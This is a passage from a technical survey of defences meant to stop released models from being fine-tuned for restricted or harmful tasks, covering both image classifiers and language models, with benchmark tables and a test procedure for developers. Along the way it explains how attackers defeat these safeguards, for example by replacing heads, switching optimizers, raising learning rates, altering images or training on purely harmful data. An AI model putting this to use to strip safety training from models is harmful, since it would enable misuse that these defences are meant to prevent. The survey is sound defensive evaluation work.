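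In practice, the penalty that weight decay puts on large weights works against a head that needs a weight of 100, and rounding errors can swamp a very small feature. Real defences also change the features in nonlinear ways, so a trained network usually mixes the cases. Still, the example shows why one failed probe is weak evidence of protection. Gradient descent that stops after 1,000 steps gives 80% for both the rescaled features and the partly collapsed ones, but a better attack would change only the first result.

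### SOPHON with a new head

SOPHON is the most interesting defence to test this way because its objective only measures outputs. Deng and colleagues ran this test on their CAFormer classifier for ImageNette, with CIFAR-10 as the restricted domain. The attacker trained for 20 epochs with the Momentum optimizer and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Training from scratch reached an average accuracy of 62.7% on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

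| Model | As released | Old head, all weights trained | New head only | New head, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 9.3 | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| NTL | 10.3 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 10.0 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

NTL's protection appears to be in the classifier head. The model performs at chance as released, but a new head on its frozen backbone performs better than one on the undefended backbone, giving an SGR of about −26. This is probably because NTL's training included CIFAR-10 images and their labels, so the backbone learned something about those classes. Replacing the head also speeds up full fine-tuning. After one epoch, the NTL model reached 38.1% with a new head, compared with 11.7% with the old one.

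SOPHON resisted all three attacks. Training can usually satisfy a penalty on outputs by changing the head, but SOPHON's simulated attacker sometimes starts with a fresh final layer. In those simulations the released head has no effect on the copy's loss, so the outer loop can only make the attack fail by changing the backbone. Deng and colleagues never trained against the head-only attack, because their simulated attacker always trains every weight, but the protection still worked against it.

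But the head-only column is a weak test of this, because even on the undefended model the attack reaches only 44.5%, much worse than training from scratch. The attack was also still improving when it stopped, having gained 2.7 points in the last five epochs. A defence therefore only had to resist a slow attack on features that were already poorly suited to the task.

The result also doesn't show whether SOPHON's features are rescaled or collapsed. During the first ten epochs, the new head scored 10.0% in all five runs, the same score it would get by giving every image the same answer on ten equally common classes. Either rescaled or collapsed features could produce this score. Solving for the head directly on standardised features would distinguish the two, but the published tests don't include this.

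Deng and colleagues also did not try a new head with the attacks that eventually broke SOPHON, 50 epochs of Adam or Adadelta, which started from the released head. They tested new heads only with Momentum, which failed with the released head too. For NTL, a new head made full fine-tuning faster. If the same is true of SOPHON, an attacker can do better than the 75.6% that Adam reached with the released head.

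### An independent test of SOPHON and NTL

In 2025, Hong and colleagues attacked five defences under the same conditions. They used CIFAR and STL, two photo datasets with the same classes, and VGG-13, an older type of image classifier. The attacker had 10% of the restricted training data and trained for up to 50 epochs. CUTI-domain, H-NTL and CUPI-domain are later variants of NTL. The figures are accuracies on the restricted images.

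| Defence | As released | Old head retrained, backbone frozen | New head, backbone frozen | New head, all weights | Old head, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 37.8 | 17.6 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 53.1 | 58.4 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 24.5 | 16.8 | 68.5 | 72.9 |

SOPHON did worst here under full fine-tuning, and its results differed greatly from the 13% to 15% that Deng and colleagues reported. But this version of SOPHON performed poorly even before the attacks, so the difference shouldn't count as a clear refutation. Its accuracy on permitted images was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an undefended model, and it still classified a quarter of the restricted images correctly. The same implementation worked much better on digits (95.2% on permitted sets and 9.9%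 on restricted ones), but Hong and colleagues ran the attacks only on CIFAR and STL.

The benchmark also lacks an undefended model that went through the same fine-tuning. The nearest substitute is the undefended model as released, which scored 65.7% on the restricted images because the two datasets share their classes. The attacker who fine-tuned SOPHON with its old head ended 7 points higher. So the defence didn't remove the capability the undefended model started with, though it may have reduced what further training could add. Together with the Adam and Adadelta results, this makes it likely that SOPHON's protection against full fine-tuning depends heavily on the set-up.

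The low numbers in the table, which make CUTI-domain appear to resist every attack, need as much scrutiny as the high ones. Full fine-tuning with the old head also lowered CUTI-domain's accuracy on permitted images from 85.1% to 10.1%. The attack seems to have wrecked the whole network, which suggests a bad learning rate or some other training failure. In general, the attacks that failed on restricted images also left the model close to useless on permitted ones, whereas SOPHON kept 68.0% accuracy on permitted images and H-NTL, with its old head, kept 84.7%. A real attacker who saw a model collapse like this would change the settings and try again. Such changes can matter a lot, since full fine-tuning of H-NTL reached 10.4% accuracy on restricted images with a new head and 53.3% with the old one.

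Hong and colleagues also trained new heads on 10% of the permitted images, and these results serve as a control for the frozen-backbone columns. The heads reached between 84% and 87% for NTL and its variants and 71.9% for SOPHON, so the head training works when the features are good. The failures on restricted images are therefore due to the features, although the test again can't distinguish a collapse from a severe rescaling.

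NTL's results with new heads are therefore inconsistent. The head-only attack reached 56.2% accuracy in the CAFormer test and 9.6% on VGG-13. Ding and colleagues tried nine pairs of digit datasets and found accuracies from 12.8% to 90.6%. With street-view house numbers permitted and MNIST-M restricted, NTL did not lower the new head's accuracy (71.5% before protection, 72.6% after). With the handwritten USPS digits permitted and synthetic digits restricted, it lowered the accuracy from 87.1% to 28.2%. This variation is unsurprising because NTL's distance term ignores the classes.

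### New heads on features protected by the condition-number method

The condition-number method is designed to produce the rescaled case, so how the attacker trains the head should matter a great deal. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing ResNet-18 backbones and training linear heads for 50 epochs, first with SGD (ordinary gradient descent on small batches) and then with Adam. They averaged the accuracies over five checkpoints.

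| Task | SGD: undefended | SGD: defended | SGD: SGR | Adam: undefended | Adam: defended | Adam: SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.3 | 22.7 | 20.99 | 35.6 | 30.4 | 14.54 |
| Food-101 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 4.65 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 2.92 |
| Flowers-102 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 5.61 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.93 |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 11.7 | 7.8 | 35.58 | 17.3 | 15.6 | 10.09 |

Adam lowered the SGR on every task. On VMMRdb-196 it doubled the defended model's accuracy and narrowed the gap to the undefended model from 3.9 points to 1.7. On Flowers-102 it removed almost all of the protection. Both results match what the two-feature example predicts. Adam's correction is only partial because the slow directions in a real network usually combine many features.

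On Stanford Cars, by contrast, the SGR fell from 21 to about 15, but the accuracy gap only narrowed from 5.6 points to 5.2. The SGR fell mostly because both models improved. Adam may have been too slow to close the gap in 50 epochs, or the backbone may have lost some information about cars. The backbone may also be worse in general, since immunizing a ResNet-18 against Stanford Cars lowered its ImageNet accuracy by almost 6 points in the original tests by Zheng and colleagues. Solving for the head directly would show how much of the gap is due to slow training. Li and colleagues don't report such a solution, so their results probably understate what an attacker can recover.

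They did try to undo the rescaling in another way, by changing the attacker's training images. The attacker adjusts each pixel by at most 1/255, too little for a person to notice, and chooses the changes to do two things. A simulated head that trains on the altered images should do well on unaltered ones, and the features should spread over more directions. Li and colleagues measure the spread with the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F^\top F$, it is

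$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This quantity equals $k$ when $k$ directions are equally strong and the rest have zero strength. In the two-feature example, rescaling lowers it from 1.47 to 1.00. On Flowers-102, immunization lowered it from 2.26 to 1.39, and the altered images raised it back to 2.11.

Altering the images lowered the SGR from 20.99 to −2.25 on Stanford Cars and from 5.61 to −1.43 on Flowers-102, so the defence no longer had any measurable effect on either. Random pixel changes of the same size did not weaken the defence on Flowers-102 (5.87) or Food-101 (4.83), which means the attack depends on the choice of changes. Li and colleagues always scored the simulated head on images that they had neither altered nor used to fit it, to prevent the alterations from simply encoding the labels in the images.

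The protection held up best on VMMRdb-196, with an SGR of 26.55. This is also the task where the participation ratio, which immunization had lowered from 1.76 to 1.23, recovered only about half of that loss, to 1.48. This fits the idea that the protection consists mainly of compressing the features into a few directions.

This attack is rather laborious and requires the weights, because the attacker has to compute gradients through the backbone. For a linear head, decorrelating the stored features has the same aim and takes far less work, but Li and colleagues do not report testing it.

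Protection also depends on the defender's training images. For Stanford Cars, it drops by two-thirds if the defender has only the class names and immunizes on synthetic images. Even this result looks better than it is because of the checkpoints used. By epoch 50, new heads on the supposedly protected backbone matched or beat heads on the undefended one in all three tasks tested: 33.0% against 33.0% on Stanford Cars, 79.9% against 78.1% on Flowers-102 and 15.3% against 14.7% on VMMRdb-196.

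### New heads on features protected by CLAMP

CLAMP is meant to keep the attacker's updates small, so an obvious test is to vary their size. Li and colleagues raised the new head's learning rate from its usual $10^{-2}$ and also measured the undefended model at each rate.

| Task | SGR at $10^{-2}$ | SGR at $3 \times 10^{-2}$ | SGR at $10^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 38.05 | 28.50 | 23.19 |
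| Flowers-102 | 20.58 | 12.85 | 6.87 |

One simple way to get this pattern is to shrink all the features. Suppose a defence multiplies every feature by $s$, so that the scores are $sWf(x)$. Write $V = sW$ for the head that this amounts to on the original features. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $s$ times the gradient with respect to $V$, and a change in $W$ changes $V$ by a further factor of $s$. One step of gradient descent is therefore

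$$V_{t+1} = V_t - a s^2\, \nabla L(V_t)$$

Shrinking the features to a tenth of their size has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 100, so the attacker can cancel it by multiplying the learning rate by 100. It is unclear whether CLAMP shrinks features this way, but comparing their average size before and after immunization would be an easy check.

The original learning rate also seems to have been too low for the undefended model. With the CLAMP settings, a new head on an undefended ResNet-18 averaged 42.7% accuracy on Flowers-102. In the condition-number tests, where Li and colleagues used the best learning rate for each dataset, the figure was 75.2%. The training recipes differ in other ways, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a drop from 43% to 34% under the CLAMP settings is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who could reach 75%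 without the defence.

Altering the training images by up to 2/255 per pixel also weakened CLAMP. On Flowers-102, the defended model's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.3% while the undefended model's stayed at about 42%, and the SGR fell to 4.78. On Food-101, both models gained 5 points, so the defended model's gain is little evidence that the attack weakened the defence, which is a good reason to run every new attack on both models.

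CLAMP's best result is on Stanford Cars, where its SGR was still 23 at the highest learning rate and 17 with altered images. But Li and colleagues changed only one thing at a time in these tests. They didn't try Adam on CLAMP or combine a higher learning rate with altered images, and an attacker could do both.

### EncoderLock once the encoder is no longer frozen

EncoderLock has the strongest results against new heads, and Ding and colleagues tested more kinds of head than anyone else. New heads did only slightly better when trained on the entire restricted training set instead of a tenth of it. For three pairs of digit datasets, Ding and colleagues also compared a new head on the protected encoder with a model trained from scratch, and the new head did worse. They call an encoder secure if the new head does worse in this comparison and accuracy on the permitted task drops by less than 2%.

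Badly scaled features could still explain why all the heads failed. Ding and colleagues stopped training a head if its accuracy did not improve for ten epochs, which would end a slow attack before it made progress.

Everything above also assumes a frozen encoder, and the paper contains no experiment in which the attacker trains the encoder too.

There is reason to doubt that EncoderLock's protection would survive full fine-tuning. Its simulated attacker retrains only the head, which makes the method similar to adversarial censoring, and censoring had no visible effect once Henderson and colleagues let the attacker fine-tune a small language model. The benchmark by Hong and colleagues doesn't include EncoderLock, but it shows that results with a frozen backbone can be a poor guide to full fine-tuning. New heads on the frozen CUPI-domain backbone got 12.1%, while training all the weights got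 58.4%. For H-NTL, the best results were 10.0% with the backbone frozen and 53.3% with it unfrozen.

Ding and colleagues also applied only a random share of EncoderLock's weight changes and found that restricted accuracy kept falling as the share grew. An attacker who reverses some of the changes therefore gets some of the accuracy back. Fine-tuning wouldn't need to find the original values exactly, and most of the network is intact because EncoderLock changes only a small fraction of the weights. But even a small number of changes can be hard to repair if they block the gradients that would repair them, which could happen if a layer outputs zero for every restricted image.

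In one of the paper's examples, Ding and colleagues protected a vision transformer from Facebook whose unprotected weights are still available for download, so an attacker could use those without fine-tuning anything. EncoderLock can only help with a released model if the original was never public.

For now, the evidence supports using EncoderLock behind an interface that returns only features. A developer who wants to publish the weights should first test the protection by fine-tuning the whole protected encoder on restricted data, which takes little computation for a ResNet-18.

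### A test procedure

These tests assume that the developer has a set of labelled restricted images that the defence never used. The developer should run each attack on the defended model, the undefended model and a network with random weights, with the same amount of tuning for all three.

1. **Look at the features.** Run the restricted images through the frozen backbone, store the features in high precision and subtract their mean. Compare their size and their singular values with those of the undefended model. If they are practically identical for all images, they have collapsed.
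2. **Solve for a head.** Standardise the features and compute the best linear head directly, with several strengths of penalty on large weights. Then train a head with one hidden layer on the same standardised features. Do the same with permitted images, where it should work.
3. **Train a head by gradient descent.** Use the raw features, SGD and Adam, and learning rates that span a factor of at least 1,000. The difference from step 2 shows how much of the protection is only delay.
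4. **Train all the weights.** Start once from the released head, once from a random head and once from the best head found in step 2. Use Momentum, Adam and Adadelta, since SOPHON resisted the first and not the other two.
5. **Keep going.** Continue well past the point where the undefended model levels off, and don't stop because accuracy is flat. In the Adam attack by Deng and colleagues, SOPHON was at 10.0% after 10 epochs, 23.2% after 15, 50.2% after 20 and 75.6% after 50.
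6. **Report the best attack.** Choose the settings on separate validation images and give the best run as well as the average. With Adagrad, SOPHON's average after 50 epochs was 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32.4 points, so some runs must have done far better than the average. An attacker only needs one of them.

The patterns of results have fairly clear readings:

| Result | Likely explanation | What it means for a released model |
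|---|---|---|
| A new head quickly matches the undefended model | Only the old head was spoiled | No protection |
| Gradient descent is slow, but the direct solution works | The features are rescaled | A delay that a competent attacker can skip |
| Every head fails, but training all the weights works | The features have collapsed and the backbone can relearn them | Protection only where users can't train the backbone |
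| Every attack fails on the defended model and works on the undefended one | The defence resists this range of attacks | Protection up to the longest attack tested |
| The attack also fails on the undefended model | The attack is too weak, or the model was never useful for the task | No conclusion |
| Accuracy on permitted images collapses during the attack | Training broke down | Repeat with a lower learning rate |

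For the third and fourth rows, a comparison with training from scratch then shows whether the released weights still help the attacker.

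## Choosing between the two levels in a language model

Language models have a weakness similar to the one exposed by the tests with new heads, although those tests have no direct counterpart here because someone who fine-tunes a language model can keep its output layer. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token. If a defence changes only the last few layers, the earlier ones still compute what the harmful task needs, and fine-tuning only has to repair the last few, which amount to one large classifier head. Choosing between the two levels of defence is therefore largely a matter of choosing how deep in the network to place the protection.

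### RepNoise and its three loss terms

RepNoise is designed to protect every layer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it on

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term keeps the loss on harmless text low, and the last raises the loss on harmful answers. Together they make up an output-only defence, which the paper calls adversarial loss and uses for comparison. The noise term works at the representation level, pushing the activations that harmful text produces at each layer towards random Gaussian noise.

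The reason for adding noise comes from information theory. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the activations it produces at some layer, and $Y$ the output that later layers compute from $Z$. Then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. As with new heads on an image encoder, retraining the later layers could not help if $Z$ revealed nothing about $X$.

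In practice, RepNoise uses the MMD distance, as NTL does, to compare the distribution of harmful activations with the noise distribution. Matching these distributions is weaker than the argument requires, because it doesn't guarantee that the activations lose information. Suppose a layer gives each harmful text a different number, and these numbers follow the same Gaussian distribution as the noise. The distance is then zero, but the activations have lost no information because each text still has its own number. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether RepNoise removes information.

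In the main test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm. A classifier then scored the model's answers for harmfulness.

| Defence | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
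| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The output-only defence slowed down the mildest attack and had no effect on the stronger ones. Adding the noise term made the difference. (The score measures how harmful the text looks, not how useful it is. A network with random weights reached 0.86 after 10,000 examples, and it can hardly have given competent help.)

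RepNoise had little effect on permitted uses. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%, and the protected model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. However, harmless fine-tuning may weaken the defence. When the protected model was first trained on one of these tasks, the mildest attack brought its score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without that training.

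RepNoise also protects against new kinds of harm, as long as they come from the same dataset. When Rosati and colleagues left five BeaverTails categories out of the defence and attacked with those, the score stayed at or below 0.14. But harmful questions from another dataset, HEx-PHI, could break the defence, and a defence built with harmful questions did not prevent fine-tuning for toxic text. They also write that higher learning rates and more data can defeat RepNoise, that it is sensitive to its settings, and that it needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each question. They think a real defender is unlikely to have data so similar to the attacker's.

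### How deep the protection has to go

Rosati and colleagues repeated the defence while keeping some layers fixed, to find out which layers matter. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The table shows the harmfulness score after three attacks.

| Layers the defence could not change | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 1,000 examples, medium learning rate |
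|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output layer | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer before the output layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Changing the output layer makes no difference to the protection, and changing the late layers mostly doesn't either. A defence that leaves the earliest third of the network unchanged gives no protection, even if it can alter the other two-thirds. This fits the comparison with a classifier head, because the attacker's training can rebuild everything above the early features when they are intact.

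The 0.67 for the last layer is hard to explain, because freezing all of layers 20–31, which include it, gave 0.13. Results may vary a lot from run to run, which would also make the numbers for the middle layers less certain. The result for layers 0–10 is more convincing because it is the same under all three attacks. But a method this sensitive to its settings might have needed different ones when a third of the network was frozen.

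Two further measurements support the idea that adversarial loss is shallow. Adversarial loss changed the weights most in the last layers, while RepNoise's changes were spread more evenly. Rosati and colleagues also applied the output layer to the activations of every earlier layer to measure how likely harmful text was at each one. Adversarial loss lowered this likelihood mainly near the end of the network, whereas RepNoise lowered it throughout. This second measurement only detects information in a form the output layer can use, so it could miss harmful features that earlier layers store differently.

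Rosati and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell harmful from harmless text, using the average activations for 15,000 examples. The probes were less accurate on a model trained with an early version of RepNoise than on the original model or one trained with adversarial loss. Harmful fine-tuning did not raise their accuracy on any model, which suggests that such training mostly uses information the model already has.

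Recognising a harmful question is different from being able to answer it, so a probe for harmfulness is weak evidence of whether the model can still explain, for example, how to make a dangerous substance. To refuse a harmful request, the model also needs some sign that the request is harmful, and RepNoise didn't remove that sign completely. Harmful and harmless text still separated along one of the two main directions of variation in the last layer. The probe results therefore support the claim that RepNoise changes the features, but they don't show that it removes the harmful knowledge.

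### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues rely on simulated fine-tuning instead. Their method, TAR, uses nested loops like SOPHON's and trains the model on

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

The first term in TAR's objective measures the model after a simulated attack of 64 steps. The last term keeps the activations $h$ for harmless text close to their values before TAR training. TAR therefore constrains the model's representations, but only for permitted uses.

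For hazardous knowledge, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the negative entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is lowest when all tokens are equally likely. SOPHON's uniform-distribution loss has the same target. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to raise the cross-entropy loss, but the defence made that loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack and left it low in later ones. When they used entropy instead, the simulated attack eventually failed from start to finish.

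TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons and cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is a representation-level method that disrupts the activations for hazardous text without simulating an attack.

| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | Other subjects, undefended → TAR |
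|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

RMU and TAR look about equally good before the attacks, but only TAR still works afterwards. This is good evidence for simulating the attack, though RMU was a fairly weak baseline because its objective doesn't account for fine-tuning. TAR also failed in some cases that its averages don't show. Its protection varied under parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and under some learning rates that the simulation hadn't covered.

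The defence makes the model much worse at permitted uses. Accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, compared with about one point for RepNoise on a different model. Few developers would accept the larger drop in a general-purpose model.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Here $L_{\text{TR}}$ is a preference loss, which is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training and 74.5% for a Llama-2 model protected with RepNoise. This is probably because a model that refuses still has the knowledge and writing skill to give a harmful answer, so an attacker only has to change when the model uses them.

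### SEAM and CTRAP

If a model can always learn to stop refusing, a defender can try to make the model useless once it has done so. SEAM and CTRAP take this approach by tying harmful training to a decline in general ability. TAR does not, since its loss function concerns only the hazardous output.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, base SEAM on two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless data. One step of harmful training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by about

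$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

If the cosine is negative, this change is positive and the model gets worse at harmless tasks. With a cosine of −0.5, both gradients of length 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step of harmful training adds about 0.02 to the harmless loss. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine. By the same formula, harmless training raises the harmful loss, so ordinary users are unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

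The objective has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful data, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The other trains the model on refusals written by GPT-4o, which also helps preserve its general ability.

Minimising the cosine normally requires second derivatives. SEAM avoids computing them by measuring how a gradient changes when the weights move slightly in a direction $v$:

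$$H v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Each training step then needs only a few gradients instead of a long simulated attack. The defence used 500 steps and 4,000 harmful examples. Wang and colleagues report that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters showed low harmfulness after mild attacks, and that their general performance collapsed after strong ones.

However, the condition on the cosine holds at the released weights, and the gradients change as soon as training moves away from them. Even at the released weights, the condition is incomplete, because some small change to the weights lowers both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

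CTRAP measures the collapse directly. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CTRAP*, take one simulated step of harmful training and then measure how close the model is to repeating a fixed word, such as "error", whatever the prompt:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - a\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)\big)$$

$L_{\text{collapse}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the fixed word on general conversation. The model should behave normally as released and move towards collapse when someone trains it on harmful data. Yi and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-9B with training sets of different sizes that contained only harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of question-and-answer pairs that a moderation model judged harmful.

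| Defence | 100 examples | 300 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 43.8 | 65.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 39.7 | 62.6 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 47.1 | 66.9 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11.3 |

CTRAP did far better than the other defences, though its score had begun to rise by 500 examples. RepNoise did much worse than its own paper reported. Yi and colleagues saw the same on Llama-2-7B, where RepNoise delayed harmful learning but the training loss fell to the undefended level after about 400 steps. They argue that removing selected knowledge can't work for long because the model keeps its general ability to learn.

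The attacker in these tests uses a company's fine-tuning service, where the company chooses the training procedure. Collapse is a stronger deterrent there than for a released model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can return to the original file after a failed run and loses only the cost of that run. As *A Few Steps Further* notes, once a model is released, nothing ensures that harmful training will make it collapse.

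### AntiDote

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) avoids the computation needed to simulate fine-tuning by training a second neural network that produces an attack in one pass. This network takes the language model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs LoRA weights that should make the model answer, so the attack changes as the defence changes the activations.

The two networks train in turns. While the attacker's network is fixed, the defender adjusts LoRA weights of its own to minimise

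$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(y_{\text{safe}}) - \log p(y_{\text{harmful}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and both probabilities come from the model with the attack applied. Two further terms preserve general ability, and the defender computes them without the attack so that the two goals interfere less.

AntiDote is a parameter-level defence, although it uses activations. The activations only help the simulated attacker, and the objective depends on which answer the model prefers and does not require harmful features to disappear.

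The main test involved fine-tuning ten models on data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless. The figures are the percentage of each model's answers that were harmful, for three of the ten.

| Model | No defence | RepNoise | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 38.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 43.5 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

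AntiDote was best on nine of the ten models, but Booster's much simpler penalty achieved most of the same reduction. AntiDote also did worse than Booster when the harmless part of the data was maths problems (8.8% versus 6.5%) and against some prompts that hide a harmful request among innocent ones. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the activations look normal in such cases, so their method has little to react to.

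Booster does well in this table, but its performance depends heavily on the attack. In the CTRAP tests, it had no effect once the fine-tuning data consisted of 500 harmful examples and nothing else. Making a fifth of the data harmful is a realistic attack on a fine-tuning service that screens uploads, but someone with the weights has no reason to dilute the harmful data. The threat model in *AntiDote* allows any fine-tuning, which is much broader than what this table tests.

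### Gradient Immunity and the layer that has to stay

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed component between the last transformer layer and the output layer to stop training signals from harmful examples from reaching the layers before it. RepNoise's freezing experiment suggests that protection matters least at this end of the network.

The component has two parts. Let the row vector $h$ be the activations that reach it and $W$ a fixed matrix. The first part rescales $h$ and the second restores it:

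$$y = (hWh^\top)\,h, \qquad y\,(yWy^\top)^{-1/3} = h$$

The model's answers therefore stay the same. Huang and colleagues choose $W$ so that $hW$ is almost zero for a reference set of harmful examples. Every term in the gradient of the first part contains $hW$, so the gradient is also almost zero for those examples.

The second part cancels this effect, however. A function followed by its inverse leaves its input unchanged, so the combined derivative is the identity and ordinary differentiation passes the gradient through in full. The protection has to come from an extra rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is below a threshold. Huang and colleagues use such a rule in their experiments, but it is part of the training computation, and removing it would not change the network's forward calculation.

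The threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the component. Huang and colleagues call this a "partially protected" release and assume that the provider secures the component, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring layers. They describe their attempt at merging as preliminary. An image-classifier defence that works only if the attacker keeps the old head relies on the same assumption. In an ordinary release of weights, there is no reason to expect attackers to leave such parts alone.

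Within these limits, the component worked. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to an undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 74% on one benchmark and from 3.5% to 78% on another. With the component, the rates did not change, as expected when the rule blocks every training example. The developers had built or calibrated the rule with the attacker's own data. On the harder benchmark, the rule also blocked 31% of harmless examples for Llama and 21% for Qwen3-14B.

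The method's coverage is also limited, since the exact version can handle only 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate version can handle several hundred, but with 500 it let through only a little over 60% of harmless data. In another test, training on data outside the calibration set at a high learning rate changed the activations so much that the rule no longer blocked any harmful examples.

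### Abilities the model does not yet have

All of these methods suppress something the model already knows or can do. A developer may also want to prevent a model from learning something new, such as private facts about particular people. In that case, the model does not yet have fully formed harmful features to remove.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block the routes by which the model would learn. The method has three stages:

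1. Fine-tune a disposable copy briefly on examples from the forbidden domain.
2. Find the internal units whose inputs rise most during this training.
3. Return to the original weights and train those units to receive strongly negative inputs on forbidden text, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving harmless ones.

The third stage works because of the activation function in these models, $\text{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$. Its slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.03 at $u = -5$ and about −0.0004 at $u = -10$. The training signal through a unit is proportional to this slope, so a strongly negative input makes the unit learn very slowly. With a threshold $\tau < 0$, the loss for each selected unit is

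$$L_{\text{seal}} = \max(0,\, u - \tau)^2$$

This is a representation-level objective, although the defender uses a short simulated attack to choose the units.

Li and colleagues tested it with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The models had not been trained on 20 of these authors. The attacker then trained the models on facts about those 20, and the table shows how much the models could reproduce after five epochs. "Same facts" means the defender had used the attacker's exact examples, and "other facts" means the defender had used different facts about the same authors.

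| Model | Undefended | Defended with other facts | Defended with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The defence roughly halves learning when the defender has the exact facts, but a developer who wants to keep out unknown information won't have them. When the defender uses other facts, the gains are small, and there is no gain on the largest Qwen model.

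The measured slopes help explain this. On Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average slope of the selected units by only about 24% on the defender's examples and 23% on the attacker's. Reductions of this size slow learning somewhat, but the theory describes slopes close to zero. The slope also fell by 11% on harmless text, which limits how much stronger the developer could make the sealing.

The results were better for removing hazardous knowledge that a model already had. After 125 steps of retraining, Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on biosecurity questions with sealing, compared with 65.4% without a defence. But it scored 34.8% with RMU and 35.7% with RepNoise, so sealing improved little on existing representation-level methods in that test. The attack also lasted only 150 steps.

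### Never learning the features

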